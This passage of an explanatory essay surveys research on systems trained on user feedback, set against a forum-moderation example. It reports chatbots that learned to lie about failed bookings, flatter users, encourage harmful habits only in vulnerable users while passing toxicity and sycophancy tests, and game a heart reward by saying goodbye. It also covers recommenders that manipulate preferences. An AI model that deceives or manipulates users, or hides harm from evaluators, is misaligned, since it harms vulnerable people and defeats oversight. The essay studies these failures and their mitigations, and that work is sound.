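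They tested this with a simple game. A player who cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round, so a learner trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate. Learners given ordinary short-sighted training did not. They then trained many such learners side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large groups, the learners often ended up cooperating, because those that happened to cooperate scored better and were copied.

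Another method, Q-learning, failed without any copying. Even when set to ignore future points, it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so it credited the current move with points the previous one had earned.

Cooperation in this game stands for anything that pays off by changing later conditions. A platform that tries several bandits and keeps the one with the fewest harmful messages after a month does the same kind of copying by hand. It might well keep a bandit that happened to reduce harmful messages by driving people away.

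Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the game but not in a simulated news recommender.

### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied how a chatbot behaves when it is trained to win users' approval. They had Llama-3-8B talk with simulated users, and a language model rated the conversations as those users would. They then trained the chatbot to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, and repeated the process with new conversations from the updated chatbot.

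| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Say it had succeeded, or talk the user out of going |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user trying it and having a good experience | Leave out the drawbacks |
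| Politics | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

At first, all the simulated users rewarded this behavior. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% did. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in that 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The vulnerable users were easy to spot because their background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues report that the result held without those descriptions.

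Standard tests did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot's scores for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were no different from before training. A moderating system could do something similar by sending harsh messages only to the few users who would quit after one, which would hardly change the overall departure rate.

The safeguards also did badly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data improved the chatbot's test scores but had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when that data made up 75% of the total. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead talked users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

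No people took part, and the researchers call the feedback in the harmful-advice setting unrealistic. The experiment is also weak evidence against long-term planning, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the chatbot did not become significantly more harmful. In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot gave only one reply, which made the task effectively a contextual bandit, so it learned to manipulate users without planning ahead.

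In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the settings for 11 models and made half of the simulated users vulnerable. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy setting (rank correlation with size of −0.84), but more in the advice (0.81) and politics (0.72) settings. In therapy, safe replies could also earn high ratings, and the larger models tended to find them. Most of the safety benchmarks tested did not predict which models would become harmful.

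The training method may matter as well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so training mostly reinforced what the model already tended to say. The 2024 experiment picked the extremes from 160 conversations, where a rare harmful reply could rank highest. The newer study also relied on simulated feedback, and its largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so we can't infer much about the strongest current chatbots from either experiment.

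### Hearts and thumbs-ups from real users

Companies have trained chatbots on real people's approval, with milder but recognizable results. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would get a heart from the user. They then rewarded the chatbot for high predictions, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live randomized test, the version with the strongest heart reward received 28% more hearts. (Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so that is 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies.)

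People often give a heart as they sign off, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. It asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The heart reward included no penalty for ending a conversation, just as the forum's total included none for users leaving.

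Hearts are also a poor way to judge refusals. Users rarely give them hearts, so the prediction model gave low scores even to justified refusals. Filtering the model's training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to compensate. Rewarding a chatbot when users keep talking would probably create the same bias, because refusals can discourage people from continuing.

Meta has tried predicting whether users of its social chatbots will continue a conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used these predictions only to select training examples, and describes reinforcement learning on such signals as an open problem. Even the main reward model, trained on annotators' preferences, could be misleading. One version of the chatbot won more than 70% of its comparisons on user conversations when scored by that model, but engagement fell in the live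 test.

Live tests can also mislead, even with real users and random assignment. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes may have combined to cause the behavior, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B tests had looked good because the people who tried the model liked it, but OpenAI wasn't measuring the harm.

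### Looking further ahead

OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is an argument for planning ahead, but it applies only to some kinds of influence.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives one example where planning further ahead makes a system behave better and one where it makes it behave worse. In the first, a system that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, because the click comes immediately and the user's loss of trust comes later. A system that plans further ahead avoids it. In the second, a system can show conspiracy posts to a man named Bob, who rates the first post at −100 but, once it has convinced him, rates each later one at +100. A system that plans one step ahead doesn't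 show him any. A system that plans three steps ahead turns him into a conspiracy theorist, because his ratings over those steps add up to +100.

It is hard to decide whether Bob's original preferences or his new ones should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find problems with all of them. One of the most cautious allows a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as doing nothing. In moderation, this rule could forbid an ordinary warning, because Dana might object to it while still angry in the bicycle thread but be grateful for it once calmer. The rule also considers only Dana's preferences, although the warning is mainly meant to protect the commenter Dana insulted.

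### Deciding which effects count

Moderation is meant to change behavior, so influencing users isn't objectionable in itself. Krueger and colleagues make the same point about a system that warns drivers of collisions, which works by preventing the collisions it predicts.

The objection also applies outside sequential training. Suppose a bandit is rewarded when a user goes 28 days without breaking the rules. A user who quits on the first day earns it the full reward, so it can learn which intervention makes people quit without planning ahead. A system that does plan has more ways to make users quit, such as wearing them down with petty deletions over weeks. Switching to a bandit but keeping a bad reward therefore removes only some of the danger.

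Changing the reward has a larger effect. In the forum, the platform could add 0.001 to the score for every harmless message lost. Warnings would then have the best (lowest) score, 1.96, compared with 2.60 for unpredictable deletions. But somebody has to choose the size of the penalty, and at 0.0004 per message, unpredictable deletions would still score best.

Fixed limits are less sensitive to such guesses. The platform could reject any policy that causes more than two departures or loses more than 5% of harmless messages, then choose the one with the least harm. Only warning users and doing nothing meet both limits, and warning users causes less harm. Han and colleagues suggest a similar limit for their chatbot, which would pursue hearts only while its replies stayed helpful enough. Under a fixed limit, no reduction in harm can offset driving out many annoying users. But the platform would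 need an exception for bans that a human moderator has approved, or it could protect its worst harassers.

Limits work only on what the platform measures, as when the booking chatbot switched from lying to discouragement. A platform should therefore measure departures separately among people who appeal or complain, because an average over all users could hide departures in this group.

A platform can also restrict what the system is able to do. A system that chooses from a short list of interventions prewritten by people has little room to manipulate users, though it can still hound them with repeated interventions. A language model that writes a new warning for each user, and is rewarded when the user stops posting, has much more. Before using such a model, a platform could test it as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) did, in experiments with people in the United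 States, Britain and India that measured both how readily a model used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behavior changed. This would flag a warning that worked by frightening people, even if it reduced harmful messages.
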